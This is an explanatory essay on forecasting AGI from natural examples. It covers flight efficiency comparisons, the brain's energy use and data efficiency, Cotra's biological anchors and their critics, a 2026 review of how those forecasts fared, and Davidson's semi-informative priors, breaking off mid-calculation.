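The winner depends on the measure. On the same amount of energy, the monarch butterfly goes 3,000 to 20,000 times as far as the best machine, a model airplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. *Flights of wonder*, a short post about the study, estimates that a monarch can fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry. But a monarch weighs only about half a gram, so it falls behind both airliners when the measure also counts the mass moved. The albatross wins on that measure, scoring roughly 2 to 8 times as high as the 747. Neither animal can carry people, if that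 is what the device is for.

Some simple physics explains why the second column varies so much less than the first. In level flight, the thrust has to match the drag, and the drag is the flyer's weight divided by its ratio of lift to drag. The energy used is thrust times distance, divided by the efficiency of the engine or muscle. With g for the strength of gravity (9.8 m/s²), this gives

mass × distance ÷ energy = efficiency × (lift ÷ drag) ÷ g

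A 747 has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 17 and turns about 35 per cent of its fuel energy into thrust, so it should score

0.35 × 17 ÷ 9.8 ≈ 0.61

which is exactly the middle estimate in the table. An albatross has a ratio of about 20, but its muscles turn only about 20 per cent of their fuel into work, so it should score about 0.41. It scores 2.2 because it takes most of its energy from the wind, and the study doesn't count that energy. In calm air the bird would have to flap, and would probably do slightly worse than the 747. The albatross's lead is therefore evidence that soaring saves a lot of energy, but not that muscle and feathers are better than jet engines and metal wings.

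The sample is small, and AI Impacts chose it informally. The group wanted to include tiny drones but found no data on them, and says it added several airplanes "for reasons that are now obscure". The high and low figures for the butterfly differ by a factor of six. According to *Flights of wonder*, some researchers have estimated how monarchs fly by weighting dead ones with plasticine and throwing them across a room. Neither evolution nor any of the engineers optimised only for these two measures.

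The Wright Flyer's row may be the most useful one for a forecaster. The Flyer was the first successful airplane, even though it was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross at moving mass over distance. The 747, which flew decades later, is about 15 times more efficient than the Flyer and still less efficient than the albatross. Someone who expected no airplane until engineers could match the albatross's efficiency would have been wrong by decades.

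A single case can't show whether this pattern is typical. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a plan to study 32 problems, from jumping to detecting light, and measure how long engineers take to go from half of nature's performance to matching it, and then to doubling it. The results would be more useful to a forecaster than either existing study, but AI Impacts hasn't published any.

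### When a missing feature counts against a forecast

Forecasters still have to decide which of nature's advantages matter. In the essay that compared early engines with bird muscle, Kokotajlo proposed a test for anyone who argues that AGI is far away because nobody can build some feature of the brain. They have to show both that AGI probably needs the feature and that engineers won't work it out fairly soon once they have enough computing power.

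He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued well that flying machines were far off because nobody could match a bird's energy efficiency or control. He says both arguments would have been wrong, because flight didn't require that much efficiency and control was easier to achieve than expected. He is right about control, which the Wrights mastered in about five years. The point about efficiency is less clear, because small steam engines used too much water for long flights. Flight did require some efficiency, though far less than a bird's.

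Both parts of the test are therefore matters of degree. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI needs a feature, and a 40 per cent chance that the feature would then take more than ten years to find, the objection implies a 20 per cent chance of a delay that long.

### The brain's energy use

Christiano assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts and the V100 chip 5 × 10¹³ on 300 watts. On those figures, the brain does 300 times as much computation per watt. He reduced this to between 10 and 100 times, partly because the brain may do only a tenth as much computation as he assumed, and partly because the chip calculates more precisely than a brain probably needs to.

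The gap has shrunk since then. Nvidia rates its B200, a leading data-centre chip of 2025, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 1,000 watts. If the chip delivers 40 per cent of its rating in practice, as Christiano's figure implies the V100 does, the brain is about 55 times more efficient, down from 300 times. By the same calculation, an ordinary Celeron processor from 2000 was about 2 million times less efficient than the brain.

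Comparing the energy used on whole tasks avoids having to guess how much the brain computes. In August 2025 Google said that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and most people would need longer than that to write a decent answer. Difficult requests, which can keep a model working for hours, use far more energy.

Training uses energy much less efficiently than a brain does. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 310 million kilowatt-hours to train Grok 4, its leading model of 2025. A brain uses about 3,500 in its first 20 years, so the training run took as much energy as nearly 90,000 brains use in that time. But at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost about $25 million, which a large AI company can easily afford. The company can then run as many copies of the trained model as its chips allow, while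 every child has to learn from scratch.

The brain's energy efficiency therefore fails the first part of Kokotajlo's test. A company could build AGI without it, so the brain's 20 watts are a poor reason to expect a long wait. Efficiency would matter more for a battery-powered robot, and it would affect how many machines people could run. A billion machines at 20 kilowatts each would need more than five times the electricity the world now generates.

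### Learning from little data

The brain also learns from far fewer examples than large language models do. Children hear roughly 10 to 100 million words during early development, while developers train many large language models on 1 to 10 trillion, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). That is a gap of 10,000 to 1,000,000 times. Flapping Airplanes, a startup that raised $180 million to work on the problem, puts the gap at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times, The Decoder reports.

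These ratios are partly unfair to the models, because a model that has read 10 trillion words can discuss tax law in a dozen languages, which no five-year-old can do. Children also learn from seeing and handling things and from people who respond to them, and a word count leaves this out.

A fairer method is to train a small model on as much language as a child hears, and then test both on the same skill. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) compares results from many such experiments. Children handle sentence structure much as adults do by about five, after hearing some 50 million words. The models learn a lot of grammar from their first 10 million words but gain less than expected from the next 90 million. Some hardly beat chance at forming questions, whether trained on 10 million words or 100 million. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into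 a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. Most five-year-olds can do this, so a gap remains even when children and models get about the same amount of language.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, found a possible reason. He used checklists on which parents had marked the words their children could say, for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, a child's odds of saying a given word grow with age as

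odds ∝ age^κ

If every word a child heard counted equally, κ would be 1. Frank estimated it at between 10.6 and 13.3. If a child has an even chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance would rise to only 53 per cent by 20 months with κ = 1. With κ = 10.6, the odds triple ((20/18)^10.6 ≈ 3) and the chance rises to 75 per cent.

He then trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models improved at a steady rate with each additional word, whereas children learned more from each word than from the one before.

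Frank suggests that children learn words faster as they get older because their brains mature and because they use the language they already know to work out new words. The second explanation is more encouraging for AI. A large trained model can often use an invented word correctly after seeing a single definition, so it may learn some things quickly once it knows enough. But as Frank notes, models usually need vastly more data than a child hears before they can do this. His evidence also comes from fitting curves to parents' reports, so it can't show what causes the acceleration.

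Developers can make up for some of the missing data by using more computation. They train several models on the same text many times, limit how closely each can memorise it, and average the results. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that with unlimited computation such methods would match a standard approach on 5.17 times less text. *q0* (2026) reports a 12.9-fold reduction, but against a different baseline, so the two figures can't be compared to measure a year's progress. A 13-fold reduction would shrink the gap of four to six orders of magnitude by about one, leaving a gap of roughly 800-fold to 80,000-fold.

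Progress has been faster in narrower tasks. Later in the year Kokotajlo published his essay, a program called EfficientZero learned a set of Atari games from two hours of play each and beat the human benchmark score on the typical game. DQN, a program from the previous decade, needed about 500 times as much play to reach a similar level. Video games are small, predictable worlds, but this result shows that a large gap in data efficiency can close within a few years.

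Whether AGI needs to learn from little data depends on the work it has to do. Text is plentiful, and once a company has paid to train a model on it, every copy benefits. But some jobs produce very few examples. If a system had to see 100,000 attempts at running a small business for a year, somebody would have to supply 100,000 business-years of experience or a very good simulation. And nobody has written down most of the ward routines that a new nurse picks up from colleagues.

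### Whether human learning proves that a better method exists

Some researchers treat human learning itself as an existence proof. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, with no one scoring each move. Evolution may explain some of this advantage, because our ancestors needed to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years. But it can't have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, and people learn those efficiently too. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning, and calls this "a proof that it can be done".

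The human brain proves that efficient learning is possible in principle, but it is weaker evidence that engineers can achieve it soon. Sutskever himself says that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make the brain's method harder to copy. And although mathematics is recent in evolutionary terms, students learn it using much older abilities, such as a sense of space and a capacity for language. The Transmitter describes how animals inherit circuits that let them perform complex tasks with little experience. The instructions for these circuits have to fit in the genome, a limit known as the "genomic bottleneck".

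That bottleneck is small, which helps Sutskever's case. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. Ten trillion words of text take up about 80,000 times as much space. The genome can't hold anything close to that much information, so children must inherit mainly a good way of learning, along with some useful starting assumptions.

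Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, uses the same point in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. People used it to invent farming, science and rockets, though it evolved for none of them. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, without anyone starting a research project first. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple learning method remains undiscovered, and that language models don't have it. He guesses that this method could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, and that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

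One objection is that somebody would have found such a method by now if it existed. Byrnes replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof might still be elegant. Mathematicians working with AI proved it in November 2026, when the problem was 167 years old, which supports his point that a solution can exist long before anyone finds it. But the proof also casts some doubt on his forecast that language models would be no more than useful tools in the search for a new method, because models that help settle such problems might find the method themselves.

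Some people think that scale will make it unnecessary for a model to keep learning as a person does. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out their case by comparison with the airplane, which needed powerful engines and large fixed wings but didn't need to flap. In the same way, a model might not need to keep learning if it can hold enough notes and documents in its context window and look up the rest. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that this will be enough, because the context window is limited and finding the right document is hard. The comparison also assumes that notes and searches can replace learning as propellers replaced flapping, but nobody has yet shown that they can do everything learning does.

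Even if AGI needs a new method, it isn't necessarily far off. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the discoveries that led to today's language models: modern deep learning (2010), the design behind language models (2017), chatbots (2022), and models that reason at length before they answer (2024). If the missing method is about as big an advance as one of these, finding it might take two to seven years. But the list also has a 43-year gap before 2010, and it includes only the ideas that worked.

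By Kokotajlo's test, learning from little data is therefore more likely to be necessary than energy efficiency is. It probably isn't necessary for well-documented work, but it may be for much of the rest. AGI has to do both kinds of work, so a forecaster should allow for some delay from this gap, though very little if they care mainly about mathematics or software.

### Mistakes on easy questions

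People also seem to be more dependable than AI on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the test can measure both whether a model can answer correctly and whether it does so every time.

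The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, 92.4 per cent. The weakest of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chart scored 18.6 per cent.

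These scores overstate how often a model fails at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. People also make careless mistakes. They averaged 83.7 per cent on SimpleBench, another test of everyday reasoning, though only nine people took it. Its makers have now crossed out their statement that people beat every model.

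Reliability matters more the longer a machine works unchecked. A system that gets 97 per cent of its steps right, with errors occurring at random, will complete four steps in a row correctly 89 per cent of the time, but a hundred in a row only 5 per cent of the time. A person who reviews each answer can tolerate that error rate, but for a machine that runs a warehouse overnight, reliability easily passes the first part of Kokotajlo's test.

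Engineers already have ways to make an unreliable system more reliable. If a model with a 3 per cent error rate answers three times and takes the majority answer, it will be wrong only about 0.3 per cent of the time, as long as its errors are independent. They often aren't, since a model that misreads a picture once may well misread it the same way again. Kelly and colleagues found that 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from visual perception, and that giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. Unreliability is therefore likely to cause longer delays for machines that have to watch a hospital ward or a building site than for those that work mainly with text.

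## Forecasting AGI from the brain's computing power, and how the forecast fared by 2026

The brain's power consumption of 20 watts is little help in predicting when machines will match it. Forecasters have relied much more on the amount of computation the brain does. They estimate that amount, allow for engineers being less efficient than evolution, and work out when somebody will be able to afford enough computation. People have made such forecasts for almost 40 years, so we can now check some of them.

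### Moravec's brain-sized computer

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, because programmers had already written software that did some of its work, such as detecting edges and movement. He judged that matching a retina would take about a billion calculations per second. The whole brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise:

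10⁹ × 10,000 = 10¹³ calculations per second

He then extended the trend in computing power and predicted human-level AI by 2010, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Alexander writes that computers reached the power Moravec had projected for 2010 two years early, but human-level AI didn't arrive at that point.

Moravec forecast the hardware well, but a computer as fast as a brain also needs the right program. Developers now get that program by training a neural network, which takes far more computation than running the network afterwards. Forecasters who use the brain as a target therefore have to estimate how much computation training takes, as well as the brain's speed.

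### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more careful estimate of the brain's speed in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. One of Carlsmith's methods counts the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where neurons connect, and each one passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal:

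lowest: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

highest: 10¹⁵ × 2 × 100 = 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. One reason for that ceiling is that, by Landauer's principle, anything running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, and real neurons are far less efficient than that limit allows.

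The estimate is still very loose, because nobody knows how much of a synapse's chemistry matters to thinking, and the allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP per signal is a judgement about that. But a single B200 chip is already rated at more than twice the brain's speed by Carlsmith's central estimate. If he is even roughly right, computer speed is no longer the obstacle.

### A billion seconds of childhood and youth

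Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, took up the question of training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, first considered how much computation a brain does while its owner grows up and learns a trade. She allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

10²⁴ FLOP was only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, at a cost of around $1 million. If that had been enough, any large technology company could easily have paid for it.

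Cotra therefore moved this "lifetime anchor" up by three orders of magnitude, to 10²⁷ FLOP. She did this because AI systems already needed far more experience than people do, and to allow for whatever babies inherit from evolution. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. Cotra admitted that she chose the size of the shift "somewhat arbitrarily".

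She then gave no probability to amounts of computation below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP, because companies had already tried them, and cut the probability of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

### How much worse than a brain?

Cotra also had to decide how a network built by engineers would compare with a brain of the same speed. Christiano's comparisons of engineered devices with natural ones suggested that engineers do about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than nature, give or take one order of magnitude. On that evidence alone, a network would need to run at about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to match a brain.

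Other evidence suggested a smaller gap. AlphaStar used about as much computation per second as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to consider them about equally sophisticated. A useful AI system also doesn't need to do everything a brain does to keep an animal alive. She settled on a gap of one order of magnitude, which put her estimate at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

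### The neural-network anchors

Cotra gave most weight to estimates that combine this brain-sized network with what researchers know about training. The calculation has three factors:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

A model has had one second of experience when it has taken in as much as a person would in one second, such as three or four words of text. Cotra calls the number of seconds per data point the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A second or so is enough for predicting the next word, but the horizon might be years for running a company, because a bad decision can take that long to show.

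The number of data points depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Cotra estimated that a network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them. Earlier training runs suggested that the data needed grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, so a network twice as large needs about 74 per cent more data. Her results imply roughly 10¹⁴ data points for a network of this size. With a horizon of nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, the total is

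10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models with a short horizon could do a lot of valuable work, including customer service and routine programming. But an AI system that could take over most jobs would probably have to learn new skills as quickly as a person does. Evolution had selected for fast learning in animals over many generations, each lasting months or years, and she thought training a model to learn that fast might need a similarly long horizon. A shorter horizon might be enough, though, if people gave the model feedback at each step or if skills it learned on short tasks carried over to long ones.

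She therefore used three horizons and added three other anchors. The table gives her median for each, assuming 2020 methods, and the probability she assigned to it.

| Anchor | What sets the cost of training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, plus an allowance | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with about 32 seconds per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
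| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with about nine hours per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with about a year per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

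Some later summaries differ from the original. For example, Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

Cotra gave good reasons to doubt some of her anchors. A mouse's genome is about as long as a person's. If genome length determined the cost, training a mouse-sized network to learn new video games as fast as people do should have cost only about $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn new skills this way, with little success.

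### From computation to a date

To get a date, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford these amounts. She assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost of the largest run to double every two years after that until it reached about 1 per cent of the largest country's economic output.

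Her figures for the near future were remarkably good. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so it should have bought four times as much by 2025:

4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar × $1 billion = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The training run for Grok 4, xAI's model of 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶.

Combining costs with anchors gave a 10 per cent chance that a developer could afford the necessary training run by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and an almost 80 per cent chance by 2100. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, says in his Cold Takes summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, that readers can roughly treat these as the chances that the AI exists. Cotra assumed that if the true requirement was higher than every anchor, nobody would meet it this century.

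Cotra's target also differed slightly from AGI. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said she was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could do that and still be worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note that announced her work, Cotra called her estimates "very much in flux". *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 2 per cent on her conservative assumptions, 18 per cent on her best guess and 45 per cent on her aggressive assumptions.

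### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation in such different ways that knowing how much one needs barely helps in estimating how much the other needs. He compared the method to noticing that a brain runs on 20 watts and concluding that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

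A bird's power was a fairly useful target for engine builders because the same physics of lift governs birds and airplanes. Nobody has found a comparable equation linking FLOP to intelligence. Researchers have measured how a given type of network improves with more computation, but the resulting curves don't show where a brain would fall.

Yudkowsky also expected AI researchers to change their methods, which would soon make estimates of the computing power needed, based on the networks of 2020, irrelevant. He thought AGI would come sooner than Cotra did. He gave few numbers, but he did offer the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

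Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's argument doesn't require today's kind of neural network to be the one that succeeds. He developed the point on Cold Takes in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training a gigantic network by brute force is an expensive way to build AI, and he agreed that developers probably won't do exactly that. But if they could do it by some date, a cheaper method would only make AI arrive sooner. The calculation therefore gives a rough latest date, as long as data and other necessities don't delay AI for longer than computation does.

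This is a good answer to the worry about new methods but a weaker one to the complaint about brains, because Cotra's latest date still depends on a brain-sized network being big enough. Only the evolution anchor allows for something much more demanding. Karnofsky also claims less for the analysis than Cotra did. In a passage he quotes, she said it could give a "useful median estimate even if TAI is produced through a very different path". A median should be too early about as often as it is too late, whereas a latest date should nearly always be too late. Anyone who planned around 2052 as the most likely date was using the number in the way Karnofsky advised against.

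*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* expresses doubt that Cotra's combined distribution should make anyone much more certain about the date than they already were, because the distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude.

### Why 2052 now looks too late

By February 2026 most forecasts of AGI ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander thinks that the structure of Cotra's forecast was sound and that she mainly went wrong by underestimating the growth of effective computation, which is the computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. She expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7, according to a 2025 review by John Crox that compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data.

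Small differences in annual growth matter a great deal because the gap was so large. Alexander puts it at twelve orders of magnitude, which is about the distance from the biggest training runs of 2020 to the medium-horizon anchor. The time needed to cover it is

at 3.6 times a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years

at 10.7 times a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) = 12 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the slower rate gives 2042 and the faster one gives 2032.

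Even 2042 is a decade earlier than Cotra's median, because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Her assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms for the following years imply growth of about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, close to her forecast.

Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI's figure is 3 times. The amount of computation in the largest runs also grew faster than expected, by a factor of 3.6 a year instead of about 2.8. If Cotra had used Epoch AI's figure for algorithms and changed nothing else, effective computation in her model would have grown by a factor of about 8.3 a year and covered the distance in 13 years.

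She had taken her figure from a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could aim directly at a simple image test but not at a system that nobody had built. Alexander says later research found the opposite, that progress tends to be much faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do than on old, easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

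Some readers had questioned the estimate of algorithmic progress early on. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that an elaborate model could depend on one or two numbers, and that the one for algorithms had little evidence behind it. Hobbhahn guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also objected that her forecast was too confident because it used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges. Her best guess gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

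When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date is in line with current opinion among forecasters, but that doesn't show the model is right, since many of them learned to think about the subject from Cotra's work. Nobody can yet check the prediction against the arrival of AGI.

### Whether the anchors themselves were sound

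Other critics think Alexander judges the anchors too leniently. He defends them partly by saying that the highest and lowest cancel out, so a forecaster who kept only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days would get almost the same answer. His critics reply that having a bad estimate on either side doesn't make the middle estimate any better.

The argument about averaging is partly right. Suppose somebody estimates a quantity by multiplying five guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power of √5). But this works only if each guess has something to do with the quantity. If the number of nematodes in the world has no bearing on how much computation AGI needs, including it in the average doesn't help.

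Even large errors in the anchors, however, have a limited effect on the date. The medium-horizon anchor could be a thousand times too high or too low, and that would move the date by only about three years at growth of 10.7 times a year, compared with more than five at 3.6 times a year. As long as growth stays this fast, the date depends more on the growth rate than on the biology. This makes the forecast less sensitive to mistakes about the brain, but it also means that the brain adds little to the forecast.

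Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* repeats a subtler criticism from David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's essay. He observed that the allowance of about 2.5 orders of magnitude came mostly from things like dialysis machines and solar panels, which have almost nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020. Cotra needed a figure for the algorithms of one particular year, but the same comparisons would have given a similar allowance in 2000 or 2040.

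The size of the problem depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Over 20 years, progress at Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year reduces the computation needed by a factor of 190 (1.3²⁰), compared with 3.5 billion (3²⁰) at 3 times a year. Alexander's correction to the growth rate therefore makes Schneider-Joseph's objection more serious. If algorithms improve that fast, a forecaster has to know whether the brain comparison applies to the methods of 2010, 2020 or 2030, which can't be determined by comparing a dialysis machine with a kidney.

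The objection is weaker against Cotra's comparison of AlphaStar with a bee and her estimate of how much data a network needs, because both depended on the AI of the time. It is stronger against the shift of three orders of magnitude in the lifetime anchor, which was based partly on Christiano's figures for manufacturing.

A reader in the discussion on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast, and that a forecaster who had assumed faster progress in algorithms would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable answer around 2050. Alexander doubts it, because Cotra had only one good study of algorithmic progress to use, and even its 16-month figure would have made her forecast too late. The reader replied that in 2022 she shortened her median to 2040 by changing about five other things. Kokotajlo has said that he put his own values into her spreadsheet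 and got a median of about 2030. Informed people could therefore get very different dates from the same biological anchors, though this doesn't show that Cotra adjusted her numbers to get a respectable answer.

Yudkowsky was right that AGI would probably come well before the 2050s, which most of Cotra's other critics at the time got wrong. But he also expected a new method to make the calculations irrelevant, and that mostly hasn't happened. The main change was that from 2024 developers trained models to reason at length before answering. Alexander regards this as a modest shift in the trend, while some of Yudkowsky's defenders count it as the kind of surprise he had in mind.

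### The anchors and the AI of late 2026

AI companies seldom publish how much computation they use for training, so any figure for 2026 is a rough estimate. If the largest runs have grown by 3.6 times a year since Grok 4, they now take about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison also has to count six years of progress at 3 times a year:

3 × 10²⁷ × 3⁶ ≈ 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

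This estimate could easily be ten times too high or low. If it is about right, the largest runs have used around 200 times as much compute as the lifetime anchor and are within a factor of five of the short-horizon anchor. They would need about 15,000 times more compute to reach the medium-horizon anchor and 50 million times more to reach the long-horizon one.

The lifetime anchor was too low. Google's PaLM passed the anchor's original estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 without transforming the economy, and the much larger models of 2026 haven't come close to causing the tenfold jump in economic growth that Cotra was forecasting. She had given that anchor only a 5 per cent chance of being right.

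It is harder to say whether the models are ahead of the other anchors. Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem is far beyond the customer service and routine programming that Cotra expected from short-horizon training, and it came before the largest runs had clearly reached her short-horizon figure. But the best models still make mistakes on easy questions, and they need far more examples than a person does, which was her main reason for expecting longer horizons.

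Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor is already wrong, because models can do most tasks that take a person a few seconds but are not yet AGI. His evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. He put that length at about six hours in February 2026, doubling every five months, which would make it about a day by December. But METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's describes how much experience it takes to score one data point in training. Models that learned mainly by predicting the next word can now finish tasks that take a person hours, so short-horizon training has carried over to longer tasks better than many people expected. Newer models also train on whole problems that take much longer than a word, so they are no longer a pure test of the short horizon.

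Whichever horizon is right, developers will need money to reach it. At 10.7 times a year, effective computation would grow 15,000-fold in about four years and 50-million-fold in seven or eight. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computation has been growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Four more years of that growth would bring it to about $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of what the world produces. Spending will have to grow more slowly well before then, as Cotra expected, and algorithms and cheaper chips would have to supply more of the growth in effective computation.

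## Turning a natural example into odds and dates

Cotra could combine measurements of the brain with trends in computing. Many other goals have no such trend, and a forecaster knows little more than that nature does it and that people have tried for decades without success. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson worked out what someone in that position should believe about AGI. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Once a year they hear how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet.

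### Counting failed years

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next try at 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n failures in a row. Davidson rejects it for AGI because it would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance in their first ten years. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* argues more generally that the rule typically overstates the chance of things that have never happened.

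Davidson's remedy is to start from a much lower first-year chance. With his central value of 1/300, the chance of success in the next year, after n failed years, is

1 ÷ (300 + n)

A forecaster would expect this after seeing one success in 300 earlier tries and then adding each new failure to the total. The hazard rate, which is the chance of success in the next year given no success so far, falls slowly from 1/300 at the start to 1/370 after 70 years.

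The 1/300 comes mainly from a list of 11 ambitious technologies that scientists set out to develop. The median time to success was 75 years, and under Davidson's rule a first-year chance of 1/76 gives even odds of success within that time. But everything on the list succeeded, so he assumed a more cautious 25 per cent chance within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-year chance of about 1/300. A study of unsolved mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170. Davidson calls all these comparisons fairly weak and thinks anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 is reasonable.

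Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) introduces the method clearly, but it wrongly gives Tom Davidson's best guess for the first-year chance as 4 per cent. That is roughly his estimate for the whole period from 2021 to 2036 when he treats each calendar year as one trial.

### Adding the chance that the goal is impossible

A natural example mainly affects a different number, the chance that the goal is impossible. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance of that, and people then try for 70 years without success. Of 1,000 goals like this one, the forecaster would expect at the outset that 300 are impossible and 700 possible.

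By Davidson's rule, the share of the possible goals that nobody has achieved after 70 years is

299 ÷ 369 ≈ 81 per cent

That leaves about 567 possible goals and all 300 impossible ones. The chance of achieving any one of the 567 in the next 20 years is

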